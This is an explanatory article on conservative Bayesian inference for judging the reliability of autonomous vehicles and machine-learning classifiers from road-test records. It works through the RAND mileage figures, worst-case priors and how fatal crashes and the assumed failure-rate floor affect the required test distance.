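# Conservative Bayesian reliability claims for autonomous vehicles and machine-learning classifiers

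## What failure-free miles can show, and why a prior is needed

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) is a statistical method for judging the reliability of a safety-critical system that has rarely or never failed in testing. An assessor states a few beliefs about the system's failure rate, such as 90% confidence that it is below a given value. The assessor then uses Bayes' theorem to combine these beliefs with the test record, and reports the lowest confidence in the safety claim that the beliefs allow. Researchers at City, University of London, and their colleagues developed CBI for conventional systems such as nuclear reactor protection. Later work extended it to autonomous vehicles and to machine-learning classifiers, which are programs that learn from examples to sort inputs such as camera images into categories.

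An acceptable self-driving car must kill so rarely that even a long test will probably include no deaths. Strigini's 2021 slides, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, give the example of a car that has driven a million miles without a fatality. A car that kills once in 100 million miles would produce this record 99% of the time, and one that kills once in 10 million miles would do so about 90% of the time, so the record does little to show which rate is right.

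### Failure rates and independent trials

For a vehicle, the convenient unit is the mile, and the unknown quantity is the probability of a fatality event per mile driven (pfm). For systems that act only when called on, such as a reactor's emergency shutdown or a classifier that receives one image at a time, the unit is the demand, and the unknown quantity is the probability of failure on demand (pfd). The mathematics is the same for both. A tester observes n miles or demands, counts k failures, and wants to show that the failure rate does not exceed a claimed bound p.

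Most of the analyses model driving as a Bernoulli process, in which every mile has the same failure probability x and the outcomes of different miles are independent. The probability that a car completes n miles without a failure is then (1 − x)ⁿ.

A program can have a failure probability even though it always responds the same way to the same inputs and internal state. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 NASA paper by Butler and Finelli, attributes the randomness to the program's inputs. These arrive from the outside world in an unpredictable sequence, and some of them trigger a design flaw, so errors occur at random even though the flaw was there from the start.

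For cars the model is an approximation. It describes a finished vehicle in unchanging conditions, but manufacturers update their vehicles while testing them, and successive miles are not strictly independent. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, defend it as a first approximation. Many vehicles carry a simple safety monitor that can, for example, bring the car to a safe stop. If this subsystem largely determines the overall failure rate, the rate may stay roughly constant while the learned parts change. They add that changes to the learned parts also change which failures the subsystem has to catch, so the defence is incomplete.

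### The classical calculation

Suppose a fleet has covered n miles without a death and its developer wants to claim a pfm no greater than p. Take a car that only just fails to deserve the claim, with a pfm a hair above p. It would get through the n miles without a death with probability of about (1 − p)ⁿ, and any worse car would do so less often. If that probability is at most 5%, an unacceptable car would rarely produce the record, and classical statistics grants 95% confidence in the claim. For a general confidence level c the condition is (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 1 − c. Taking logarithms, and reversing the inequality because ln(1 − p) is negative, gives the smallest n that suffices:

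n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p)

When p is tiny, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, and −ln(0.05) is about 3.0. So 95% confidence takes roughly 3.0/p failure-free miles.

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this formula to the fatality rate of American human drivers. In 2013, 32,719 people died on US roads over nearly 3 trillion miles, a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. With p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ and c = 0.95, the formula requires 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. When the report was published, Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles.

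The required mileage depends on the confidence level and the human benchmark. Carmakers sometimes accept 50% confidence for vehicle components, which would reduce the requirement to about 64 million miles, while 99% would raise it to about 422 million. Kalra and Paddock's benchmark counted all motor vehicles, including motorcycles, whose riders die at about 20 times the overall rate per mile. Leaving motorcycles out would lower the human rate and so raise the mileage needed to show that a car matches it. By the same arithmetic, some 1,250 cars could cover the original distance in a year, provided that nobody changed the cars during that time.

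The task takes so long because deaths are rare. Police-reported crashes happen about 190 times per 100 million miles, so the formula requires only about 1.6 million failure-free miles for them. The 275 million miles for fatalities is the best case, because it assumes that none occur. Kalra and Paddock calculated that estimating a fatality rate near the human one to within 20% would take about 8.8 billion miles, or some 400 years for the same 100 cars. They concluded that developers cannot simply "drive their way to safety".

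### Two meanings of confidence

In a classical calculation like RAND's, 95% confidence in a bound means that a car worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of a clean record, as Zhao and colleagues explain. The RAND result therefore describes how severe the test was, and does not give a 95% probability that the car is at least as safe as a human driver. Kalra and Paddock note in a footnote that once the data are in, the true rate either lies within the calculated interval or does not, so they use "confidence level" and avoid "probability".

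Bayesian confidence is a probability about the car itself. The assessor treats the unknown pfm as a random variable and describes it, before the test, by a prior distribution F. The test record then reweights every possible value x by the chance that a car with that pfm would have produced the record. After n miles without a death the posterior confidence is

P(pfm ≤ p | no deaths in n miles) = ∫₀ᵖ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x) / ∫₀¹ (1 − x)ⁿ dF(x)

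The numerator is the reweighted belief in values up to p, and the denominator is the total reweighted belief. The result is presumably what a regulator wants, but it depends on F, which the assessor has to supply.

### The 1993 arguments about ultra-high reliability

Engineers faced this problem long before self-driving cars. Civil aviation rules called for catastrophic failure conditions to occur less than once in a billion flight hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, called requirements of this order "ultra-high" and asked what evidence could show that complex software met them.

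They considered a program that has run for a time t₀ without failing, and an observer with almost no prior opinion about its reliability. For that observer, the probability that the program survives a further time t is t₀/(t₀ + t). When t equals t₀, this is one half, so after a billion hours without failure the observer has only even odds that the program will survive another billion.

They then asked what an observer would have to believe beforehand to be satisfied with less testing. In their example, the program must have a median time to failure of a million hours, and the test lasts only a thousand. Before the test, one prior that leads to the required result gives the program a 45.8% chance of surviving a million hours, and another gives it 49.9%. The test adds a few percentage points at most, so the required 50% comes mostly from the prior.

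A developer's record is one possible source of such a prior. Littlewood and Strigini treated each past project as a trial that either met its ultra-high reliability target or missed it. After n successes in n projects, an observer who started from ignorance should expect the next project to succeed with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Eight successes in eight projects thus give the ninth a 90% chance of success. Littlewood and Strigini thought even this optimistic, because no two software projects are alike in the way the formula assumes.

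Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion by a different argument. A system with a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ over a ten-hour flight has a mean time to failure of about 10¹⁰ hours. A single unit on test would run for an average of about 1.14 million years before its first failure, and 10,000 units would still need 114 years. Repairing bugs as they appear does not make the test practical. When they fitted a trend to the failure data from one experimental program, they found that it would reach the target only after 23 bugs had been removed, and that the last of these would take about 340,000 years to appear.

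They also rejected redundancy as a way to avoid this testing. Three separately written versions that vote on each output look extremely reliable if they fail independently. But in an experiment by Knight and Leveson, which ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Showing that joint failures are rare enough would require the same impossible test.

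The limit on the reliability anyone can claim depends on the system, the evidence its makers can collect about it and how much testing they can pay for. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) clarified this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back after two decades, because many readers had taken these papers to set a fixed limit. The road target of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile is about 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 25 miles per hour, more than two orders of magnitude looser than the aviation figure used in 1993. That is why the RAND answer is years of fleet driving rather than millennia, and why evidence from before the road test might make a practical difference.

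Western civil aviation authorities ask for no probabilistic demonstration about design faults and certify software on proof of good practice, according to *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022). Britain's nuclear regulator asks for good practice and also for independent checks, including statistical testing. Carmakers cannot easily adopt the aviation approach because its verification methods suit conventional software, whereas autonomous vehicles use machine learning for key functions.

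### Why a complete prior is hard to defend

If testing must be combined with earlier evidence, Bayes' theorem is the natural tool, and a textbook application requires a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible range of failure rates. The prior's exact shape matters little when the record contains many failures, but much more when it contains none. Littlewood and Strigini worked with the gamma family of distributions, where a prior with parameters a and b becomes, after k failures in n hours, a posterior with parameters a + k and b + n. The expected failure rate is the first parameter divided by the second. If b is zero and 30 failures have occurred, changing a from 1 to ½ moves the first parameter from 31 to 30.5, which lowers the expected failure rate by less than 2%. With no failures, the same change moves the first parameter from 1 to ½ and halves the expected failure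 rate.

Letting the parameter *a* go to zero to express total ignorance does not work either. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that the posterior is then not a probability distribution if no failures have been observed.

The choice of prior has a large effect on the RAND problem. Two common defaults are the uniform prior, which gives equal density to every pfm between 0 and 1, and the Jeffreys prior, whose density is proportional to 1/√(x(1 − x)) and so favours values near the ends of the range. After n clean miles, the uniform prior gives a posterior confidence of 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ⁺¹. This is the classical formula with n + 1 in place of n, so 95% confidence still requires about 3.0/p miles. Under the Jeffreys prior, 95% of the posterior probability lies below about 1.9/n, so the requirement falls to about 1.9/p. A prior that favours small values more strongly lowers it further.

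| Prior density for the pfm | Probability, before any testing, that the pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free miles for 95% posterior confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1 in 92 million | 275 million (3.0/p) |
| Jeffreys | 1 in 15,000 | 176 million (1.9/p) |
| Proportional to x^(−0.9) | 16% | 53 million (0.58/p) |

One assessor would thus accept the fatality-free record at 53 million miles and another only at 275 million. None of the priors in the table is neutral. The uniform and Jeffreys priors both put half of their probability on cars that would have a fatality event in more than half of their miles, which no engineer believes of a vehicle that is ready for the road. The last prior assigns a 16% probability that the car already matches human drivers, only because of the exponent in a formula.

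Zhao and colleagues object to complete priors because an assessor who must produce a full distribution usually picks a convenient function, which brings in assumptions the assessor never meant to make and cannot justify. With few or no failures in the data, those assumptions can decide the result. Strigini writes in a set of slides that engineers end up having to "pretend they know more than they do".

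### Partial beliefs and the worst-case prior

CBI starts from what an assessor can defend. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) introduced the approach in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*. They reasoned that nobody can assert a safety claim with certainty and that much of the doubt comes from lack of knowledge rather than chance, so expert judgement will remain part of the argument. They therefore examined the simple case of an expert who makes a claim about a failure probability.

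An expert can often justify a limited claim like this. Zhao and colleagues give the example of someone who is 80% confident that a failure rate is below 10⁻³, based on results from similar projects with similar quality practices. The few beliefs of this kind that an assessor can justify before testing make up the partial prior knowledge. Infinitely many prior distributions fit them. In the example, the 80% probability could lie almost at zero or just under 10⁻³, and the other 20% could lie just above 10⁻³ or far above it.

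CBI uses the worst-case prior, which is the one, among all priors consistent with the partial prior knowledge, that gives the least favourable posterior result for one particular claim given the test record. Any fuller opinion the assessor might hold that agrees with the stated beliefs would give at least as much confidence in the claim as the reported figure. CBI is part of robust Bayesian inference, which studies how far conclusions depend on priors that are hard to justify.

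One objection is that nobody actually believes the worst-case prior. Because the method uses that prior instead of a convenient curve, it may require more miles than a reasonable person would. The worst-case prior protects against wrong assumptions about whatever the assessor left open about the prior's shape, but if the expert's 80% should have been 40%, that error carries over to the result.

The worst-case prior also depends on the claim. The prior that is most pessimistic about the probability that the pfm is within a bound may not be the most pessimistic about the expected pfm. Zhao and colleagues warn that assessors who overlook this can produce an optimistic figure while believing they have been cautious. For a claim that the pfm is within a bound, after miles without a death, the worst-case prior puts all its probability on just two values, so an assessor can do the calculation by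 hand.

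## Computing the worst-case confidence from failure-free miles

Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) proved the two-point result as Theorem 1 of *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, a conference paper that Zhao and colleagues extended in their 2020 article. The theorem also covers tests in which deaths occur, but the calculation is much simpler when there are none. The theorem addresses RAND's question of how many fatality-free miles would support a claim about the pfm, but for an assessor who already knows something about the car when the road test begins.

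### The assessor's three inputs

The engineering goal ε is the pfm that the developers aimed for. It is stricter than the claimed bound p because a sensible developer builds in a margin. In the example used throughout both papers, a company wants its cars to be a hundred times safer than human drivers, so ε is 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰. It hopes to show only that the cars are as safe as human drivers, so p is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸.

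The prior confidence θ is the probability, before road testing, that the car has met this goal. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come from simulation or from verifying a simple safety subsystem.

The floor p_l is the lowest physically possible pfm. Even a car with perfect software can have a tyre burst on a motorway, so its pfm cannot be zero. Zhao and colleagues use 10⁻¹⁵ and suggest that assessors estimate the floor from statistics on such accidents.

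Written as constraints on the prior, the inputs are

P(pfm ≤ ε) = θ and P(pfm ≥ p_l) = 1

The assessor leaves open where θ lies between the floor and the goal, and where the remaining 1 − θ lies above ε.

### Why the worst case has only two points

For any prior that satisfies these constraints, ε and p divide the possible cars into three groups: those that meet the goal, those that miss the goal but satisfy the claim, and those that violate the claim. As before, observing n miles without a death multiplies the prior weight on each pfm x by (1 − x)ⁿ.

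Within each group, (1 − x)ⁿ changes continuously with x, so its average over the group, weighted by the prior, equals its value at some point in the group's range. The assessor can move all of the group's probability to that point without changing the posterior confidence. Doing this for each group turns any prior into a three-point prior that gives the same posterior confidence. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (Salako and Muhammad, 2025) proves more generally that one point per range is enough when an assessor has assigned probabilities to any number of ranges.

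The middle group is the next to go. Cars in it satisfy the claim, so any probability there raises the confidence, and it can only come out of the 1 − θ that would otherwise lie above p. The assessor has stated no belief that requires the middle group to have any probability at all. The least favourable prior therefore leaves it empty, with θ at some point x₁ no higher than ε and 1 − θ at some point x₃ above p. The posterior confidence is then

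θ(1 − x₁)ⁿ / [θ(1 − x₁)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − x₃)ⁿ]

The confidence is lowest when the good car is least likely to have a clean record and the bad car is most likely to have one. A clean record becomes less likely as the pfm rises, so the worst case puts the good car at the top of its range, at ε, and the bad car at the bottom of its range, just above p. The floor p_l affects the answer only when the test record includes deaths, because a car with an extremely low pfm would then be unlikely to have produced that record.

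The most pessimistic prior gives no probability to very dangerous cars, because failure-free driving would soon rule them out. A car that kills once in a million miles would have a chance of about 10⁻³⁰ of covering 69 million miles without a death. A car just above the human fatality rate would do so 47% of the time, so doubt about cars that are slightly too dangerous is the hardest kind to remove by driving.

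The result depends heavily on where the assessor puts the doubt. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that the car's pfm is ε and, for lack of a better option, spreads the remaining 10% evenly over all values from ε to 1. After a million clean miles, the probability that the car violates the claim would fall from 10% to about one in nine million, compared with 9.9% under the worst-case prior. The drop is so large because the even spread, like the uniform prior, puts nearly all of the doubt on cars that would kill someone within a few thousand miles.

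No allowed prior gives exactly the worst-case value. The bad car must lie above p, because a point at p would satisfy the claim. An assessor can place the bad car as close to p as desired, and the reported confidence is the limit these priors approach. Salako and Muhammad note that worst-case priors often have this feature.

### From prior odds to miles

The calculation becomes easier if the assessor works with odds, the probability that the claim holds divided by the probability that it does not. With the points at ε and just above p, the posterior odds are

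c/(1 − c) = [θ/(1 − θ)] × [(1 − ε)/(1 − p)]ⁿ

When ε and p are tiny, (1 − ε)/(1 − p) is almost exactly e^(p − ε), so

posterior odds ≈ prior odds × e^((p − ε)n)

Each clean mile multiplies the odds by the same factor, whatever the assessor believed at the start. In the running example p − ε is 1.079 × 10⁻⁸, so the odds double about every 64 million miles. Taking logarithms gives the number of miles needed for a posterior confidence c:

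n ≈ [ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

A posterior confidence of 95% corresponds to odds of 19 to 1, and ln 19 is 2.944. For an assessor with θ = 0.9, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and ln 9 is 2.197. Dividing the difference, 0.747, by 1.079 × 10⁻⁸ gives a requirement of 69 million miles. For an assessor with θ = 0.1, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and their logarithm is −2.197. The difference is then 5.142, which gives a requirement of 476 million miles. Zhao and colleagues report both figures. The classical calculation gives 275 million miles.

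RAND's fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night, would take a little over three years to cover 69 million miles and nearly 22 years to cover 476 million. The table extends the calculation to other values of θ. Its last column gives the worst-case confidence each assessor could report after 69 million miles, the distance that satisfies the assessor with θ = 0.9.

| Prior confidence θ that the pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ | Failure-free miles for 95% confidence that it is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | Worst-case confidence after 69 million failure-free miles |
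|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 476 million | 19% |
| 0.5 | 273 million | 68% |
| 0.7 | 194 million | 83% |
| 0.8 | 144 million | 89% |
| 0.9 | 69 million | 95% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 98% |

CBI and the classical formula require the same mileage when θ is just below one half. The classical 275 million miles would multiply the odds by e^(1.079 × 10⁻⁸ × 275 million), or about 19.4. To reach final odds of 19, or 95% confidence, an assessor would therefore have to start with odds of 19/19.4 = 0.98, which is a θ of about 0.49. Assessors who start with more confidence than this need fewer miles under CBI than under the classical formula, and those who start with less need more. Under CBI, 275 million failure-free miles would take an assessor from even odds to about 95% confidence, but this does not mean that the classical calculation assumes a 50% prior.

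At θ = 0.95, the required mileage is zero. An assessor who is 95% sure that the pfm meets the goal of at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ must be at least 95% sure that it meets the weaker claim of at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The case for the car then depends entirely on the evidence that produced the 95%.

The assessor with θ = 0.9 is in nearly the same position. The 69 million miles only have to raise the confidence from 90% to 95%, and a clean record of that length is weak evidence. It is about 2.1 times as likely from a car at the engineering goal as from a car just above the human rate, and a classical analysis of it gives only 53% confidence in the claim. If the evidence before the test justified only 50% confidence instead of 90%, the correct figure after the same test would be 68%, and if it justified only 10%, the correct figure would be 19%.

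The required mileage is also sensitive to small errors in θ. An assessor who lowers θ from 0.9 to 0.85 needs another 43 million failure-free miles, an increase of more than 60%. The requirement changes this quickly because θ is so close to the 95% target. Reaching 99% confidence with θ = 0.9 takes 222 million miles, more than three times as many as reaching 95%, while the classical requirement rises only from 275 to 422 million.

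### How much the engineering goal matters

The goal ε enters the formula only through p − ε, so a hundredfold margin, as in the example, requires only slightly less mileage than a tenfold one. With θ held at 0.9, a goal of being ten times safer than human drivers would require 76 million miles instead of 69 million, and a goal of being twice as safe would require 137 million. Even a belief that the pfm is practically zero would reduce the requirement only to 68.5 million.

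For the claim of parity with human drivers, an assessor gains little from insisting on a very ambitious goal. Being 90% sure that a car is ten times safer than a human is a weaker belief than being 90% sure that it is a hundred times safer, and presumably easier to defend, yet it requires only 7 million more miles. If moving to the weaker goal justified raising θ from 0.9 to 0.92, the requirement would fall to about 51 million miles, fewer than the more ambitious goal needs at θ = 0.9.

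The ambitious goal matters more when the claim is also ambitious. With ε at 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ and θ at 0.9, showing with 95% confidence that the car is ten times safer than human drivers takes about 760 million failure-free miles, compared with 2.75 billion under the classical formula. If the goal were exactly ten times the human level of safety, no number of failure-free miles could support the claim in this way.

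### Why no amount of driving supports a bound below the goal

As the claimed bound p approaches ε, the required mileage grows without limit. The two points of the worst-case prior move closer together, and a good car and a bad car with almost the same pfm produce almost the same records. With θ = 0.9, CBI requires more miles than the classical formula when p is below about 1.33ε. At p = 1.1ε, CBI needs about 69 billion miles and the classical formula 25 billion. Zhao and colleagues point out that this reversal occurs at any confidence level, for claims close enough to the goal. When p equals ε, the multiplier e^((p − ε)n) is 1, so the worst-case confidence stays at θ however far the car is driven.

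The worst-case confidence is zero for any claimed bound below ε. Suppose the developer wants to claim a pfm of at most 5.45 × 10⁻¹¹, which is half the goal. The assessor has stated a 90% probability that the pfm is at most ε, but all of that probability could lie between 5.45 × 10⁻¹¹ and ε, leaving none for the new claim. Bayes' theorem only reweights the probability in the prior, so no record, however long, could then raise the confidence above zero.

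A reader may reasonably find this result absurd. The classical formula would give 95% confidence in the same claim after about 55 billion failure-free miles, and anyone who saw such a record would probably conclude that the car was better than its designers had intended. Salako and Muhammad discuss a similar zero in a different CBI problem and call the objection misguided. In their view, a conservative result can only reflect the assessor's limited beliefs and the observations. Zhao and colleagues also see consistency with those beliefs as the method's strength.

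An assessor who would be persuaded by 55 billion failure-free miles must already have thought a pfm below 5.45 × 10⁻¹¹ at least possible, and can include that belief in the prior. Zhao and colleagues note that evidence for a bound below ε would add another constraint and make the results less pessimistic. Suppose the assessor adds a 50% confidence that the pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻¹¹, a thousandth of the human rate. The worst-case prior now has three points: 50% at that value, 40% just above the claimed bound and 10% just above ε. Reaching 95% confidence then takes about 63 billion failure-free miles. The extra belief makes the claim possible in principle, though RAND's 100 cars would need nearly 2,900 years to drive that far.

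Additional beliefs help with ordinary claims too, because each one restricts where the worst-case prior can put its probability. According to Salako and Muhammad, as the assessor divides the range into more and narrower intervals and gives each one a probability, the worst-case answer approaches the one that a complete prior would give. An assessor can therefore choose how much of the prior to specify, but specifying less means that more miles are needed to support the same claim.

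### A modest target

The same formula gives much more comfortable numbers when the requirement is less extreme. Zhao and colleagues have in mind vehicles for industrial or agricultural work in restricted areas, and the 2019 paper also mentions inspection robots on offshore rigs. Their example has a claimed bound of one failure in 1,000 miles (p = 10⁻³) and an engineering goal of one in 10,000 (ε = 10⁻⁴). With θ = 0.9 the calculation is

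n ≈ 0.747 / (10⁻³ − 10⁻⁴) ≈ 830 miles

Zhao and colleagues give the result as less than 1,000 miles. A farm vehicle working at 10 miles per hour would cover that distance in 83 hours. With θ = 0.1 the requirement would be about 5,700 miles, and the classical formula gives about 3,000.

All of these distances are feasible to drive, including the classical one. Prior knowledge therefore helps less in practice here than the ratio suggests, since a developer who cannot defend the 90% could simply drive the extra 2,200 miles. A short test does make it easier to keep the vehicle unchanged until testing ends. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) discussed the same example in a report on safety arguments for autonomous systems that use machine learning, written for Dstl, the British defence ministry's science laboratory. They concluded that CBI could reduce the testing to a feasible level if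 prior confidence is already fairly high, but that the test counts only if every mile uses the same version of the software, so frequent updates could still make the required testing prohibitive. Few developers would object to freezing a farm vehicle's software for 830 miles, but a car company would have to freeze its software for 69 million. Bloomfield was one of the originators of CBI, so the report is not a fully independent assessment of the method.

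The same formula applies to both examples, and the difference in mileage comes almost entirely from p. One requirement is 90,000 times looser than the other, so its test can be roughly 80,000 times shorter.

### Each claim has its own worst-case prior

The two points at ε and just above p are the worst case only for a claim that the pfm is within a bound. Zhao and colleagues warn against calculating other quantities from these points, and the running example shows how large the resulting error can be.

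The expected pfm is the obvious second quantity to want. It is the average of the possible failure rates, weighted by the posterior probabilities, and it equals the chance of a death in the next mile. Zhao and colleagues take its worst case from the 2011 paper that introduced CBI. With the same inputs ε and θ and a clean record of n miles, the worst-case prior again has two points. One has probability θ and lies at ε. The other has probability 1 − θ and lies at a value q that depends on n:

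expected pfm ≤ [ε(1 − ε)ⁿθ + q(1 − q)ⁿ(1 − θ)] / [(1 − ε)ⁿθ + (1 − q)ⁿ(1 − θ)]

The claimed bound p does not appear. Raising the bad car's pfm now has two opposite effects. It raises the expected pfm directly, but it also makes a clean record less likely, which reduces the weight that the bad car keeps after the test. The two effects balance at q, which Zhao and colleagues find by numerical optimisation. For θ = 0.9 and tiny failure rates, q is close to ε + 1.04/n, so the worst-case car would be expected to kill roughly once over the distance driven.

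After a million failure-free miles, q is about 10⁻⁶, nearly a hundred times the human rate. After 275 million, it is about 4 × 10⁻⁹, below the human rate. In the prior for the confidence claim, by contrast, the bad car's failure rate is just above p at every mileage.

Zhao and colleagues give two examples of borrowing. In one, an assessor uses the prior that is worst for the expected pfm to calculate the confidence that the pfm is at most p. In the other, an assessor uses the prior that is worst for that confidence to calculate the expected pfm. In their plots, both results are optimistic. The table below repeats both calculations for the running example, with θ = 0.9 and ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰.

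| Failure-free miles | Worst-case confidence that the pfm is at most 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ | The same confidence from the borrowed prior | Worst-case expected pfm | The same expected pfm from the borrowed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 90.1% | 96.2% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ |
| 69 million | 95.0% | 96.2% | 6.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| 275 million | 99.4% | 100% | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁰ |

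The errors are largest after a short test. An assessor who borrowed the expected-pfm prior would report 96.2% confidence after a million miles and declare the 95% target met, although the stated beliefs support only 90.1%. The borrowed prior puts the doubt on a failure rate so high that even a million failure-free miles are strong evidence against it. After about 96 million miles, q falls below the claimed bound, so the borrowed prior gives no probability to failure rates that violate the claim, and the assessor would report complete certainty.

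In the reverse case, the assessor would report an expected pfm of 1.2 × 10⁻⁹ after a million miles, about nine times better than human drivers. The true worst case is 3.9 × 10⁻⁸, more than three times worse than human drivers. The only bad car that the prior for the confidence claim includes is marginally worse than a human driver, so it leaves out the possibility of a much more dangerous car that happened to get through a short test.

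At about 96 million miles, q equals p, so the two priors coincide and borrowing causes no error. Near that point the errors can be small, as the middle row shows for the expected pfm. Checking the shortcut at a single mileage could therefore mislead an assessor into relying on it at others.

The worst-case prior also depends on the kind of belief the assessor starts with. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) uses CBI to find the largest posterior expected probability that a robot fails catastrophically. In one of its scenarios, the assessor has only a confidence θ that catastrophic failure is impossible. In another, the assessor has a confidence bound like the one in the car example.

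Salako and Muhammad conclude that whether a prior is conservative depends on the observations, the beliefs the assessor can justify, the statistical model and the claim itself. The claim they study, that a system will handle its next m demands without failure, leads to a different prior, in which the position of one point depends on m. An assessor who wants to report a confidence bound, an expected pfm and a forecast for the coming year must therefore solve three separate optimisation problems. Each result is a guaranteed worst case for its own claim, although there may be no single prior that produces all three.

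## What a fatal crash does to the claim, and what current fleets' records support

All the mileages so far assume that nobody dies during the test, but a fleet that drives far enough will eventually have a fatal crash. Earlier CBI work covered only failure-free records, which suited nuclear protection systems, but Zhao and colleagues point out that AI systems do fail in operation. Theorem 1 therefore allows any number of failures k.

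### Where the worst-case prior moves

A car with a pfm of x produces k deaths in n miles with a probability proportional to xᵏ(1 − x)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Putting this in place of (1 − x)ⁿ gives the posterior confidence for a prior with θ at x₁ and 1 − θ at x₃:

θx₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ / [θx₁ᵏ(1 − x₁)ⁿ⁻ᵏ + (1 − θ)x₃ᵏ(1 − x₃)ⁿ⁻ᵏ]

The argument for two points still holds, but the points can move. If the record includes at least one death, its probability is zero for a perfect car, rises to a peak at x = k/n and then falls.

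The worst-case prior puts the bad car at the rate that makes the record most likely, which is just above p if the observed rate k/n is no higher than p, and k/n otherwise. It puts the good car at whichever end of its range makes the record least likely. In the running example (ε = 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰, p_l = 10⁻¹⁵), if the record has one death, that end is the floor, p_l, until the test passes about 106 billion miles. No company could run a test that long, so in practice the prior for this record puts the good car at a rate where a death is almost impossible.

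The assessor with θ = 0.9 reached 95% confidence after 69 million miles without a death. With one death in those miles, the confidence would be only about 1.7 in a million, because a car at the floor would produce that record about once in 14 million tests, while a car with one death per 69 million miles would produce it 37% of the time. If the good car in the calculation had stayed at the engineering goal instead of moving to the floor, the same death would have lowered the confidence to 15%, a severe drop but not one that rules out the claim.

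### The published mileages

Zhao and colleagues compared four methods on two records, using θ = 0.9 for CBI and requiring 95% confidence. One record has a single death and the other has 43. A fleet with a pfm of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹, 20% below the human rate in 2013, would be expected to have 43 deaths over the 4.97 billion miles in the RAND analysis.

| Method | Miles for a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after 1 death | Miles for a claim of 8.72 × 10⁻⁹ after 43 deaths |
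|---|---|---|
| Classical | 243 million | 4.97 billion |
| Uniform prior | 1.15 billion | 6.40 billion |
| Jeffreys prior | 948 million | 6.33 billion |
| CBI | 3.88 billion | 78.9 billion |

RAND's hypothetical fleet of 100 cars would need about 177 years to drive the smaller CBI mileage and 3,600 years to drive the larger one. Zhao and colleagues call all the mileages in the comparison prohibitive.

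The classical row supports a weaker claim than the other rows. Both of its entries match the formula n = p × [1.645/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − p)]², which gives the mileage at which a car with an observed rate of p is significantly better than human drivers. The other rows give the mileage needed to claim a pfm of at most p. For that claim, the classical method needs about 4.74/p miles after one death, or 1.15 billion, the same as the uniform prior. CBI therefore needs 3.4 times as many miles as the classical method after one death, not 16 times. After 43 deaths, the classical method needs about 6.4 billion miles for the same claim, and CBI needs 12 times as many.

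### How much depends on the floor

When the good car is at the floor, solving for the mileage gives, to a very close approximation,

n ≈ [k ln(p/p_l) + ln(c/(1 − c)) − ln(θ/(1 − θ))] / (p − p_l)

For one death and p = 4.12 × 10⁻⁹, the first term is ln(4.12 × 10⁶), or 15.23. The other two terms add up to 0.75, so the floor accounts for about 95% of the required mileage. The prior confidence, which dominated the calculation for clean records, now has little effect. An assessor with θ = 0.1 would need 4.9 billion miles, compared with 3.9 billion for one with θ = 0.9.

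The floor is also the input assessors are likely to think about least. Zhao and colleagues introduce it with "say 10⁻¹⁵". Changing only the floor gives the following results.

| Floor p_l | Miles for a claim of 4.12 × 10⁻⁹ after 1 death (θ = 0.9) |
|---|---|
| 0 | no mileage is enough |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 5.6 billion |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 3.9 billion |
| 10⁻¹² | 2.2 billion |
| 10⁻¹¹ | 1.6 billion |
| 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰ (equal to the goal) | 1.1 billion |

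Each thousandfold reduction in the floor adds about 1.7 billion miles. In the first row, the worst-case prior puts all of θ on a car that cannot kill anyone. The death rules out such a car, so Bayes' theorem reduces that probability to zero, and no later driving can raise it.

### Prudence or artefact

Zhao and colleagues defend the large difference from the RAND figures as serving public safety, because CBI keeps unwittingly optimistic assumptions out of the prior. The defence is strongest when θ rests on verification that a safety subsystem is free of faults, or nearly so. An assessor who reasons this way believes that the good car is close to perfect. If a design fault in the car then kills someone, the death refutes the belief that produced the 90%, and almost none of that confidence should remain.

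Other evidence does not have this structure. An assessor who trusts a car because of simulations and earlier test results probably takes "meeting the goal" to mean a pfm near 10⁻¹⁰, and would be astonished by 10⁻¹⁵. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, so if every vehicle had a pfm of 10⁻¹⁵, there would be one fatal event about every 300 years. The worst-case prior puts the whole 90% at 10⁻¹⁵ only because the assessor did not specify a different distribution.

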